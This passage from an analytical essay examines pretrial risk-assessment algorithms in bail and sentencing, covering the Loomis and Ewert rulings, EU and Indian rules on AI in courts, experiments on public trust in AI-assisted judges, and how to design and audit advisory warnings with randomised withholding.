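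The urn argument partly applies here. A judge knows more than the score and should use that knowledge, but extra facts usually adjust a starting estimate and rarely make it worthless. In the earlier example, half of the 200 people in the high-risk band would have a new arrest. Suppose 20 of the 100 who would have a new arrest have a steady job, as do 40 of the 100 who would not. A judge who learns that a defendant in this band has a steady job should start from 50 per cent and lower the estimate to 33 per cent, because 20 of the 60 people with jobs would have a new arrest.

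The urn argument also assumes that people use their extra information well, which most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did not. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken consider a similar possibility for programs that predict verdicts. They ask whether it would be rational for judges to always follow the predictions if doing so led to fewer mistakes on average, and answer that it depends on whether the legal system wants fewer errors in the long run or the best justice in each case. A bank can sensibly lend by category because it cares about its total losses, but the customer wants the bank to look at their particular situation.

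Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to relying on the predictions if the aim is fewer errors, but they think most legal procedures aim at individual justice. They also regard the evidence that this would reduce errors as largely hypothetical. It is less so for bail, because the mid-Atlantic study came close to finding such evidence in one city. The two aims also conflict less at bail. The weaker judges in that city became stricter after hearing about a serious crime committed by someone else. Jailing a low-risk defendant for that reason is not individual justice, and following the score would have prevented it.

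The New York study offers some evidence against Bex and Prakken's view of algorithms that predict judges' decisions. Its second model predicted those decisions without giving legal reasons, and did better than the judges at reducing crime. So a prediction of what judges usually do can contain useful information. Bex and Prakken could correctly answer that less crime is not the same as a legally correct decision, but the two are more closely related at a bail hearing than in most cases.

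Their argument has more force against recommendations than against risk scores. A score leaves open what the judge should do, but a printed recommendation to detain can easily look like the normal outcome, and the judge may feel that departing from it needs an excuse. Bex and Prakken worry that judges will feel unjustified pressure to accept the program's answer and will become intellectually lazy. There is evidence from Kentucky of something like this pressure, but no court study has measured whether judges become intellectually lazy.

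### What *Loomis* and *Ewert* require

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its measures of reoffending. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

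In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It answered his complaint about individual sentencing by noting that the risk score was one piece of information among many, and suggested that he might have won if the score had been the only factor or the deciding one.

Loomis also argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. The court thought he had enough information to do so, since he could see the questions and answers behind the score and correct any mistakes. But checking the answers can only reveal wrong inputs. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to family background, a defendant could confirm that every answer was true and still not discover the problem.

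The court did attach conditions. Judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison or to choose the terms of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include a written warning that:

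- the company keeps the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of bias against minority offenders;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population; and
- its developers did not originally design it for sentencing.

Two of the court's conditions are hard to reconcile. It allows judges to use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but forbids them to use a score to help decide whether someone goes to prison. Under the first condition, some people will go to prison who would have avoided it with a lower score, so their scores will have contributed to that decision.

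Canada's Supreme Court put more of the burden of checking a tool's accuracy on the institution using it in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk-assessment tools that the federal prison service used. He argued that nobody had shown them to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The majority held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known about the concern for years but kept using the tools without doing the research needed to resolve it. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

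In Wisconsin, the lack of local validation led only to a printed warning, while in Canada the failure to investigate a tool's validity was itself unlawful. The Canadian approach is more useful to defendants, who cannot run a validation study themselves while in custody. But it rests on a statute about prison records, so it places no direct duty on a judge at a bail hearing.

### The EU's rules for AI in courts

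The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Its preamble allows such tools to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

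This right covers advice as well as automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar contrast it with the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, which gives a right to an explanation only for solely automated decisions. The GDPR right would help someone facing a "robot judge" but not someone whose human judge had read a risk score.

Most of the new protection has yet to take effect. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts. Even then, the duties may not cover the simplest tools, because the Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce an output, and it is debatable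 whether adding up points from a fixed table qualifies.

### India's proposed ban

India's Supreme Court has proposed much stricter rules. In June 2026 it published a draft of its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, prepared by a committee that Justice P.S. Narasimha heads, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. The draft nonetheless includes a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, and it allows AI output on sentencing questions as advice, subject to the judge's independent evaluation.

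But Regulation 20 of the draft would ban "Risk Scoring" for any purpose in court, including to predict flight risk or reoffending or to decide bail. The draft defines risk scoring as using an AI system to score the probability that a person will behave in a certain way. No authority could relax the ban. It would rule out Morin-Martel's judge assistance system however accurate the predictions were, even though the judge could ignore every warning.

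Regulation 8 would make officials who use AI solely accountable for their decisions. They could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to the system's output or its opacity. This might make judges less tempted to blame a recommendation, at least in formal proceedings, though they could still mention the algorithm to a reporter. People harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court where it happened.

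The court took public comments until 15 July 2026, and in late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. Some High Courts already had their own rules. Storyboard18 reported that Kerala's policy, from July 2025, forbids district courts to use AI to reach findings or judgments. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports that Gujarat's policy, from April 2026, excludes AI from bail and sentencing considerations, and Scroll adds that breaking the policy counts as misconduct. The same month, the Punjab and Haryana High Court told judicial officers not to use tools such as ChatGPT for judgments or legal research (News Arena India, 2026).

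D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, supported a similar line in a speech on 28 November 2026. He proposed five tests for AI in courtrooms, which Jha lists in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*:

- Human judges keep control of judicial decisions.
- Courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
- Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in their cases.
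- The technology reaches people without digital access.
- Secure systems protect sensitive court data.

In Chandrachud's view, courts should not use a tool that fails any of these tests. Any bail score fails the second test, so no evidence about its accuracy or its effect on judges could make it acceptable.

In the opinion article *Supreme Court AI rules*, Sahdev (2026) defends the draft's ban because human lives are too messy and context too important to leave to code. That is a good reason to let judges depart from a score, but a weaker reason to withhold it, because Indian judges would still have to consider whether an accused person is likely to flee. The ban would make more sense if no tool had proved accurate for Indian defendants, but a court could instead require validation first, as *Ewert* suggests. Because the draft's definition of AI refers to a system that "infers, learns, and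 generates", the ban might also allow a paper checklist but prohibit a more accurate algorithm.

### Can anyone tell whether a score was decisive?

A clear advantage of banning scores from being shown to judges is that a court can find out whether someone broke the ban. Official scores leave a record, although a judge's private question to a chatbot may not. A rule that judges may see a score but must not let it decide the case is much harder to enforce, because nobody can observe how much weight a judge gives a score. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it, but the appeal court had no way to check this.

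The rule that a risk score must not be "determinative" is unclear. If it means that the score must not be the only factor, a judge can comply by naming another one. If it means that the score must never change a decision, the score is pointless, because advice is only useful if it sometimes changes decisions. In a separate opinion in *Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack distinguished between considering a score and relying on it, but her distinction has the same problem.

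The requirement to give independent reasons is easier to check, but a judge can easily satisfy it while still relying on the score. A judge who sets cash bail because of a PSA score of 5 can truthfully cite the pending charge and missed court date that produced that score. The written decision would look the same as one from a judge who had never seen the score. The requirement may still do some good by making the judge look at the record, which might contain a mistake.

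Statistics can show that scores influence decisions, but not which decisions they influence. In the final Dane County results, 42 of every 100 defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 got cash bail when the commissioner had no printout, compared with 55 when the commissioner had one. If the printout never made the commissioner more lenient towards anyone in this group, it changed the outcome in about 13 of those 55 cases. Each of the 55 defendants could therefore show only a 24 per cent chance that the printout had made the difference. An appeal court that required them to show it probably had would reject all 55 appeals, including the 13 or so in which the printout did change the outcome.

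A court could instead look for a pattern of near-automatic decisions. The EU's Court of Justice did something similar in *SCHUFA* (2023), a credit-scoring case in which low scores almost always led to refusals. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A similar test would identify a bail court that detained nearly everyone above a certain score. It would not have identified Kentucky's judges, who went against the recommendation more than half the time, even though the recommendations still changed thousands of decisions.

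The effect of the advice on a single case can be seen only if the judge commits to a decision before seeing the advice. Morin-Martel's system comes close, because it warns judges only after they have formed an intended decision. If the court recorded that intention, the record would show any switch from release to detention, and the defence could ask for the reason. Even then, judges might anticipate the algorithm's output, as the Dane County commissioner said he had partly learned to do.

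## Whether defendants and the public trust a judge who uses an algorithm

Defendants usually can't find out whether a risk score changed the decision in their case, so they have to decide how far to trust the judge who saw it. Morin-Martel calls this perceived trustworthiness and thinks courts can increase it by using the most accurate algorithm available and showing the public that it works. Most experiments so far have found no such increase, and in several of them people trusted judges less when AI was involved.

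### Why it matters whether people trust the judge

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people about why they obeyed criminal laws. According to *Big Data and Procedural Justice* (2018), belief in the legitimacy of the legal system significantly influenced their decisions not to break the law. Fair procedures, according to the article, also help protect legitimacy when authorities have to deliver bad news. Bail judges often have to give defendants bad news, and they rely on those they release to return to court.

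There is better evidence that fair treatment, trust and obedience go together than that one causes another. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports a strong connection between how court users think they were treated and how much they trust judges. But someone with little respect for the law may both break it and think badly of courts, and someone who loses a case may decide afterwards that the procedure was unfair. It is hard to separate these possibilities using interviews. A court could test for causation by giving a random half of defendants a fuller explanation of the decision and comparing how many in each half return to court.

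### Accuracy against transparency

Morin-Martel accepts that people tend to distrust algorithms. In a 2018 survey, Wang concluded that the public has "an intrinsic distrust of algorithms". In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, which is known as algorithm aversion. Many researchers blame opacity and recommend models that people can interpret. Morin-Martel disagrees, and thinks that if a court must choose between a more accurate algorithm and a more transparent one, the accurate one will do more for people's trust in the judge. He defends only the opacity that comes from complexity, and thinks courts have strong ethical reasons to refuse tools such as COMPAS, whose makers keep information secret for commercial reasons.

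His main evidence is Wang's survey. Between 65.6 and 69.7 per cent of respondents preferred an algorithm's decisions to a human's when the algorithm was more accurate. Asked to choose between a transparent algorithm and a more accurate but opaque one, 63.4 per cent chose the opaque one, while more than a third were willing to give up some accuracy for transparency.

Morin-Martel considers the objection that wanting better outcomes is not the same as trusting whoever produces them. Other research suggests that people can have one without the other. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision, yet participants viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. In a survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents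 leaned slightly towards agreeing that the benefits of AI in legal consultation outweigh the risks (an average of 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5), but slightly towards disagreeing that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased (2.92).

Morin-Martel replies that trust in algorithms is hard to separate from their outcomes, because people trust algorithms more as the algorithms get better. Studies from the 1950s and 1970s found much stronger distrust than recent ones. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported that people trusted algorithms over experts to estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph, suggest romantic matches and predict which songs would be popular, a preference they call algorithm appreciation. Morin-Martel also cites the view that people judge a procedure's fairness partly by whether they think it gets the right result, especially when the stakes are high.

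This reply explains why people might come to trust the algorithm, but a defendant has to trust the judge. On Jones's account, this includes believing the judge will care that the defendant is counting on them. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate could persuade a defendant that the judge is competent, but the defendant could still be convinced that the judge is indifferent. It also matters whose preferences the survey measured, because members of the public may picture themselves as the victims an accurate algorithm would protect, while defendants might weigh transparency differently.

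### Does an accurate algorithm have to be opaque?

According to Morin-Martel, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that no algorithm useful for high-stakes public decisions needs to be too complex for people to interpret, so courts don't have to choose between usefulness and interpretability. She also worries that when a second algorithm explains an opaque one, the explanation may be closer to a statistical guess than a true account of how the opaque one works.

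Morin-Martel answers with the New York study, where the opaque model beat a simple regression. This is some evidence against Rudin's claim, but another interpretable model might have performed closer to the opaque one, and the mid-Atlantic city's simple scores are evidence for the claim. It may be true for some courts but not others. A court with good records could find out whether it is true there by building both kinds of model and comparing them.

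Morin-Martel also cites a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that interpretable models are not always easier to understand. A complex interpretable model can confuse people so much that they explain its behaviour less well than that of some black-box models. He concludes that giving up accuracy for interpretability might not even help judges reconsider their decisions. The finding is a useful warning about long, complicated models that are interpretable only in principle, but it has little bearing on something as simple as the PSA. And if Rudin is right about explanations produced by a second algorithm, people may find such an explanation easy to follow even though it is wrong.

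Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges*, takes the more common view that defendants would be more likely to accept algorithms if courts made them more transparent. This is compatible with Wang's survey, because people may value transparency but still choose accuracy when they can't have both.

### Experiments in which an algorithm replaces the judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested the effect of transparency without making people trade it for accuracy. In the first experiment, 1,710 American adults read about a man who was denied a refund for a camera, bail on a marijuana charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. A second experiment repeated the bail story with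 5,086 people. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change to the story | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing takes place | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and an interpretable decision raised the ratings of human and AI judges by about the same amount. Together they added nearly 0.6 points, enough to offset the AI judge's disadvantage, so an AI judge that offered both seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offers neither is a low standard, but some real courts, including the one in the mid-Atlantic city, barely meet it.

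Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why people rated the algorithm as less fair. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly it considered the facts for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. This seems to support Morin-Martel's emphasis on accuracy. However, the calculation assumes that beliefs about accuracy shaped the fairness ratings. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge for another reason might have rated it both unfair and inaccurate.

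These results raise another problem for Morin-Martel. The bail story described both the human and the algorithm as able to predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". If doubts about accuracy still explain part of the gap, many participants did not believe this description of the algorithm. Published audit results might be more convincing than one sentence in a story, but a court could not assume that announcing a tool's accuracy would remove these doubts.

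Research on replacing other officials has found similar results. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, found that people considered a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm rather than an officer made it. According to *Algorithms in the court*, some studies find that the difference depends on the task. None of this research tests how people view a judge who receives an algorithm's advice and then decides, and Chen and colleagues say their experiments did not address this case.

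### Experiments in which AI helps the judge

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 American adults for *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, in roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white people. Half read a story about bail and half read one about sentencing. The judge in the story relied on expertise alone, took advice from an AI tool while also using expertise, or relied entirely on the tool.

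| Measure | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice were slightly lower when the judge took advice from AI than when the judge used no AI. The differences were statistically significant but less than a tenth of a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They may understate the effect, because the scales included statements about judges in general, and one short story is unlikely to change those views much. The third measure, in which participants chose words such as "honesty" or "biased" to describe what they had read, was more sensitive. Compared with using no AI, taking advice lowered this score by a little over a quarter as much as relying on AI completely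 did.

The study's abstract says that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did, but the results support this only weakly. Black participants gave higher average ratings across all three stories, including the one without AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race, and the pattern for procedural justice also depended on whether the decision was about bail or sentencing. A 2024 study by Kim and Peng, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that racial and ethnic minorities approved more of AI judging, although people generally preferred human judges. The same review cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42 per cent of Americans found risk scores acceptable in parole decisions and 56 per cent did not.

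British respondents reacted much more strongly to AI that summarised information for a judge without making predictions or recommendations. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) describes two experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues on a UK tribunal. When AI summarised the case documents for the judge, 21.7 per cent of respondents agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9 per cent when the story did not mention AI. When AI recorded and summarised the hearing, 14.5 per cent agreed, compared with 23.3 per cent when it was not mentioned. Many respondents saw the AI as a shortcut that did not belong in a judge's work.

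In Kenya, by contrast, Brian Flanagan and colleagues had 2,246 participants read about a judge who used legal analysis from either a human law clerk or an AI one. They found no significant difference in how legitimate participants considered the decisions. Sargeant suggests that the countries' institutions, people's existing trust in them, or the wording of the experiments might explain why the results differed from Britain's.

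The comparison may matter as well. The Kenyan judge had help in both versions, while the British and American experiments compared a judge helped by AI with one who seemed to work alone. People may object partly to judges delegating their work to anyone. If so, a bail judge who consults an algorithm would be trusted less than one who studies every file unaided, but perhaps no less than one who mostly follows the prosecutor. None of these experiments included both comparisons, so this is a guess.

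People also seem more willing to accept algorithms when they learn about judges' failings. In a German experiment that Sargeant describes, information about unequal sentencing had this effect on members of the public but not on judges, who already knew about the problem. This makes Morin-Martel's plan somewhat awkward to carry out, because to show that the judge assistance system works, a court would have to publish evidence of how often its judges go wrong without it. Rich trustworthiness requires that honesty, but the public might respond by trusting the system more and the judges less.

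### What defendants themselves think

Everyone in these experiments imagined someone else's case or a hypothetical one. Sargeant's review, which covered administrative, civil and family justice but not criminal courts, found no study of how AI had affected people in the UK whose own cases it helped to handle. In the United States, *Perceptions of Pretrial Risk Assessment* reports the views of pretrial officers, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers involved in real release decisions, but not of defendants.

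The Intercept interviewed Demontez Campbell, a defendant whom Kentucky's tool scored after his arrest for burglary. He said the arrest came from a domestic dispute at his own house. He had earlier theft and drug charges but none for violence, and he said that "on paper" he looked like "a real hardened criminal because of my past mistakes". He thought his record was misleading, though he didn't dispute its facts or complain that the tool was opaque. A judge who asked him about the dispute might have done more to change his mind than a more accurate algorithm would. One interview can't show how common this reaction is, but it gives some reason to think that a chance to speak matters more to real defendants than it seemed to in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

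### Trust that does not follow accuracy

Even if an experiment found that people trusted judges more when the judges used an algorithm, the reason would matter. Suppose researchers in two towns ask people to rate their trust in a judge from 0 to 100.

| Town | Judge alone | Judge with a useless tool | Judge with a helpful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Second town | 50 | 60 | 60 |

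In the first town, trust rises only when the decisions improve, while in the second it rises with any tool. Researchers who compared only a judge alone with a judge who had a helpful tool would find the same 10-point rise in both towns, and could easily conclude that the public rewards accuracy. Wang's survey varied accuracy but asked people which decision-maker they preferred. The experiments on assisted judges did not compare good tools with bad ones, so they cannot show whether the judges deserved the trust that people withheld.

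Some evidence suggests that the public is more like the second town. In a small American study that Sargeant describes, 15 people tried an AI tool for legal help that invented case citations and sent some users to the wrong jurisdiction. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6. In Fine and colleagues' experiment, people who thought that judges trusted AI also tended to trust it more themselves. They may have assumed that judges shared their opinion, but if a judge's confidence does persuade people, it will do so whether or not the tool works. The Dane County commissioner's sincere praise for the PSA might have won defendants' trust, although the trial detected no improvement in his decisions.

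People who try to base their trust on accuracy see only some of the mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the tool with the stricter cut-off made the most mistakes overall but the fewest mistaken releases. A public that counted only the failed releases reported in the news would trust that tool most. If people also forgive algorithms less readily than humans, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, the court would lose more trust over a failed release when an algorithm had supported it. A court that chose a tool to gain public trust would therefore have a reason to pick one that jailed too many people.

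## How the advice would have to be given and checked

No court has tried Morin-Martel's judge assistance system, so nobody knows how judges would respond to its warnings. But researchers have studied parts of the design separately, and their results bear on what the advice should contain, when the judge should get it and how a court could tell whether it helps.

### A score or a recommendation

A court can give the judge a prediction alone or add a recommendation. Kentucky's judges changed many decisions when the legislature added a recommendation to a risk level that most of them already knew, which is a reason to leave the recommendation out. McLaughlin and Spiess show in a model that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no advice if the judge is reluctant enough to depart from it.

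Leaving out the recommendation may not be enough. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people can read a recommendation into a score alone, as when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to order a test. A judge would likely read a PSA score of 6 out of 6 as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess would therefore withhold even the score in borderline cases.

A recommendation also mixes prediction with local policy. In San Francisco's pilot of the PSA from mid-2016 to mid-2017, the rules gave certain charges, such as robbery, the harshest recommendation, "Release Not Recommended", whatever the scores. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, warn that judges may take this recommendation as evidence of high risk, although people facing these charges are not necessarily riskier. Judges already tend to give the charge too much weight,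 so such a recommendation could reinforce the mistake the tool is supposed to correct.

Giving judges a score together with the facts behind it seems better, and is roughly how the Dane County commissioner chose to use his printouts. The court should also print local outcomes for people with that score, such as the share of those released who came back to court.

### Before or after the judge forms a view

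A judge who sees the score first may start from it and adjust too little. Asking the judge to make a provisional decision before seeing the score should reduce this problem, and it gives the court a record of what the judge would have done without the advice. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Raji and Liu cite, found that design features can reduce overreliance on AI advice by making people think before they accept it. The experiment did not involve judges, and nobody seems to have compared, in a real bail court, showing the score first with showing it after a provisional decision.

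*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a design close to Morin-Martel's. A person first predicts how likely a defendant is to violate the terms of release. A second program then decides whether to show the person the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the person predicts 30 per cent and the algorithm predicts 60 per cent. If the defendant went on to violate the terms, the algorithm was closer, and the researchers label the case as one where the program should give advice. If the defendant complied, they label the case as one where the program should not. From many such cases, the program learns where people tend to predict worse than the algorithm.

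Morin-Martel's system would warn the judge whenever a decision conflicted strongly enough with its prediction, even in the kinds of case where judges usually predict better than it does. A program that learned from past cases could avoid some of those warnings. But a court has outcomes only for the defendants it released, so it could not properly train the program on those it detained.

Giving the advice second also has a drawback. People like to be consistent, so a judge who has just written "release" may resist a warning that would have been persuasive a minute earlier. The best moment is probably after both lawyers have spoken but before the judge announces anything. The lawyers could then see the warning and respond to it, and the defendant would not hear the judge announce release and then order detention.

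### In every case or only in some

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to work out when a court should show the judge the PSA. Among rules based on a defendant's two risk scores and violence flag, they looked for the one that would lead to the fewest mistakes. The best rule was to show the PSA only when both scores were relatively high and the defendant had a violence flag. Only about 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, so the judge would decide the vast majority of cases without the PSA.

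Even this rule prevented only 10 misclassifications per 1,000 cases compared with never showing the PSA. The researchers picked the rule because it did best in these data, so the gain would probably be smaller in new cases. By the trial's unadjusted counts, showing every printout had appeared to help slightly more, which is a sign of how uncertain such small differences are. A similar rule for when the judge should simply follow the recommendation prevented even fewer misclassifications, 4 per 1,000 cases under the most pessimistic assumptions about the unseen outcomes.

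These results support Morin-Martel's idea that a court should give advice rarely and in extreme cases, but they do not test his system, which depends on what the judge intends. Nobody recorded judges' intentions in the trial, and the Dane County rule uses only the defendant's scores, so a judge who already intended to set cash bail would still get the printout.

The researchers also considered only rules that show the PSA either at and above a certain level of risk or at and below it. This excluded any system that gives advice at both extremes, as Morin-Martel's would. The analysis is therefore not evidence against warnings about low-risk detentions, which the New York and mid-Atlantic studies support well.

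Judges may also take warnings more seriously if they are rare. Raji and Liu cite a study of an algorithm that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, in which even a few bad predictions could cause "alert fatigue" among clinicians. Judges could react the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical defendants, a judge who released all 80 people despite the warnings would see 50 of them cause no trouble, so most of the warnings would turn out to be false alarms.

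However, judges may read too much into the absence of a warning. If they know that the system warns about very risky releases, they can reasonably infer that the risk is not extreme when no warning appears. But they might also start to treat the absence of a warning as approval of the release, even when the prediction is close to the threshold or too uncertain to be useful.

### Written reasons

A court could require judges who reject the advice to explain why in writing. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework from a nonpartisan American policy organisation, recommends that agencies record every override and the reason, and regularly publish how often overrides happen. These records could help a court notice, for example, that one judge rejects only lenient advice.

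A rule like Kentucky's, which requires judges to give reasons only when they override the advice, makes it easier to follow the advice than to reject it. Nobody has separated the effect of having to give a reason from the effect of the recommendation itself.

A fairer rule would require judges to give a reason for every detention, whatever the algorithm advised, and for every decision they change after a warning. Judges could not then avoid explaining a detention by agreeing with the algorithm, and defendants would get an explanation when they most needed one.

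### Why the proposed audit would mislead

Morin-Martel thinks courts could check the system by collecting data on the cases in which it gave a warning, and comparing the results when judges changed their decisions with the results when they did not. This comparison would be badly misleading, because when a judge changes a release to a detention, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

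Of the 80 defendants in the warnings about risky releases, 30 would have a new arrest if released. If the judge follows half of the warnings, detaining 40 people and releasing the other 40, the number of defendants with a new arrest depends on how well the judge chooses whom to detain.

| How the judge chooses | New arrests among the 40 released | Arrests prevented by detention | Needless detentions |
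|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 8 | 22 | 18 |
| No better than chance | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Badly | 22 | 8 | 32 |

The tool and the defendants are the same in every row, but auditors could fill in only the first column of numbers. If the judge chose badly, they would find that 55 per cent of the people released despite a warning had a new arrest, and might conclude that the tool was excellent and that judges should follow it more often. If the judge chose well, they would find only 20 per cent and might conclude that the tool was poor. The warnings look least accurate when the judge makes the best use of them, because that judge has information about the defendants that the tool lacks.

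Comparing misconduct rates directly would be an even worse test. People in jail cannot commit crimes in the community or choose to miss court, so the misconduct rate after a judge follows one of these warnings would be zero even if the warnings were given at random.

The comparison makes the opposite error with warnings about low-risk detentions, which look worse than they are. Suppose a judge receives 30 of these warnings and follows 15, releasing 15 people, 2 of whom are arrested again. The other 15 people stay in jail and have no new arrests. The cases in which the judge followed the warning have the higher misconduct rate, although 13 people avoided a needless detention. A court that relied on this comparison would keep the warnings that lead to detention and drop the ones that lead to release.

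Morin-Martel also proposes that courts track detention rates, both overall and for minorities, so that they would notice a sharp rise in jailing. But courts cannot tell from a detention rate how many detentions were needless. He acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to know whether a detained person would have complied, but his audit does not address this problem.

### Withholding some warnings at random

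A court could solve most of this by having a computer withhold half of the warnings at random. Judges would record their intended decision in every case and carry it out whenever the warning was withheld.

Suppose the system now objects to a release in 160 cases, and the judge sees a warning in 80 of them. In the other 80, the judge releases everyone, and 30 people are arrested again while 50 are not. In the cases with a warning, a judge who chooses well detains 40 people and releases 40, of whom 8 are arrested again and 32 are not. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so the warnings prevented 22 new arrests (30 minus 8) and caused 18 needless detentions (50 minus 32).

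Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same subtraction for Dane County. The warnings are worth having if a needless detention is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. If the judge chose no better than chance, the court would find by the same comparison that the warnings prevented 15 arrests but caused 25 needless detentions. The court can make this comparison without knowing in advance whether the judge chooses better than chance.

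The method also works for warnings about detentions. For example, a judge might see warnings in 30 cases and release 15 of the people, 2 of whom are then arrested again. If everyone in a matching group of 30, for whom the judge saw no warnings, stayed in jail, the warnings prevented 13 needless detentions and led to 2 new arrests.

A court can justify withholding warnings in some cases until it knows that they help. A defendant whose judge gets no warning is treated as every defendant is now, and the court learns whether it should give warnings to everyone. Dane County withheld its printouts on the same basis. If the court already knew that warnings helped, there would be a strong objection to withholding one that might have kept someone out of jail or prevented a crime.

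A judge who gets only half of the warnings may respond differently from one who gets them all, so Raji and Liu's proposal to randomise judges as well as cases applies here too. Judges who know that a computer will compare their intended decision with a prediction may also become more cautious before any warning appears. Comparing them with judges who do not have the judge assistance system would reveal that change, whereas withholding individual warnings would not.

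A court needs many judges for this, because judges differ so much that two small groups could have quite different release rates by chance. If cases already go to judges at random, a court could instead compare judges who usually follow the warnings with judges who rarely do. This comparison is easier to arrange but less reliable, because judges who follow the warnings may also be better or worse at other parts of the job.

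### When the police choose the charge

Even a well-tested tool can give bad advice if someone enters the wrong facts, and some of these facts depend on a person's discretion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) describes research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where professionals resisted algorithmic tools. Where they adopted the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation.

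The booking charge is a good example. In San Francisco, the officer who brings someone in tells jail staff the charges, with almost no oversight. Lum and colleagues mention that an officer could book a person who had one illegal gun on charges for three. In theory, the prosecutor later corrects inflated charges, but this takes about 48 hours, and staff produce the PSA report within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home quickly.

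Lum and colleagues recalculated the PSA for about 1,700 settled cases from the pilot, using only the charges that had led to a conviction. In 27 per cent of cases, the original recommendation had been harsher because of charges that did not lead to a conviction. The booking charges triggered an automatic "Release Not Recommended" in 29 per cent of cases, while the conviction charges alone would have triggered it in 9 per cent.

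The 27 per cent figure is not a count of police abuses. Some people did commit the crimes in the charges that prosecutors dropped, and the main analysis left out guilty pleas that some people entered in another case. But an inflated charge can pressure someone into pleading guilty to it, and the analysis would then count the charge as justified. Boudin worked for the public defender's office, which supplied the PSA records. The researchers also had no data on what judges did with the recommendations.

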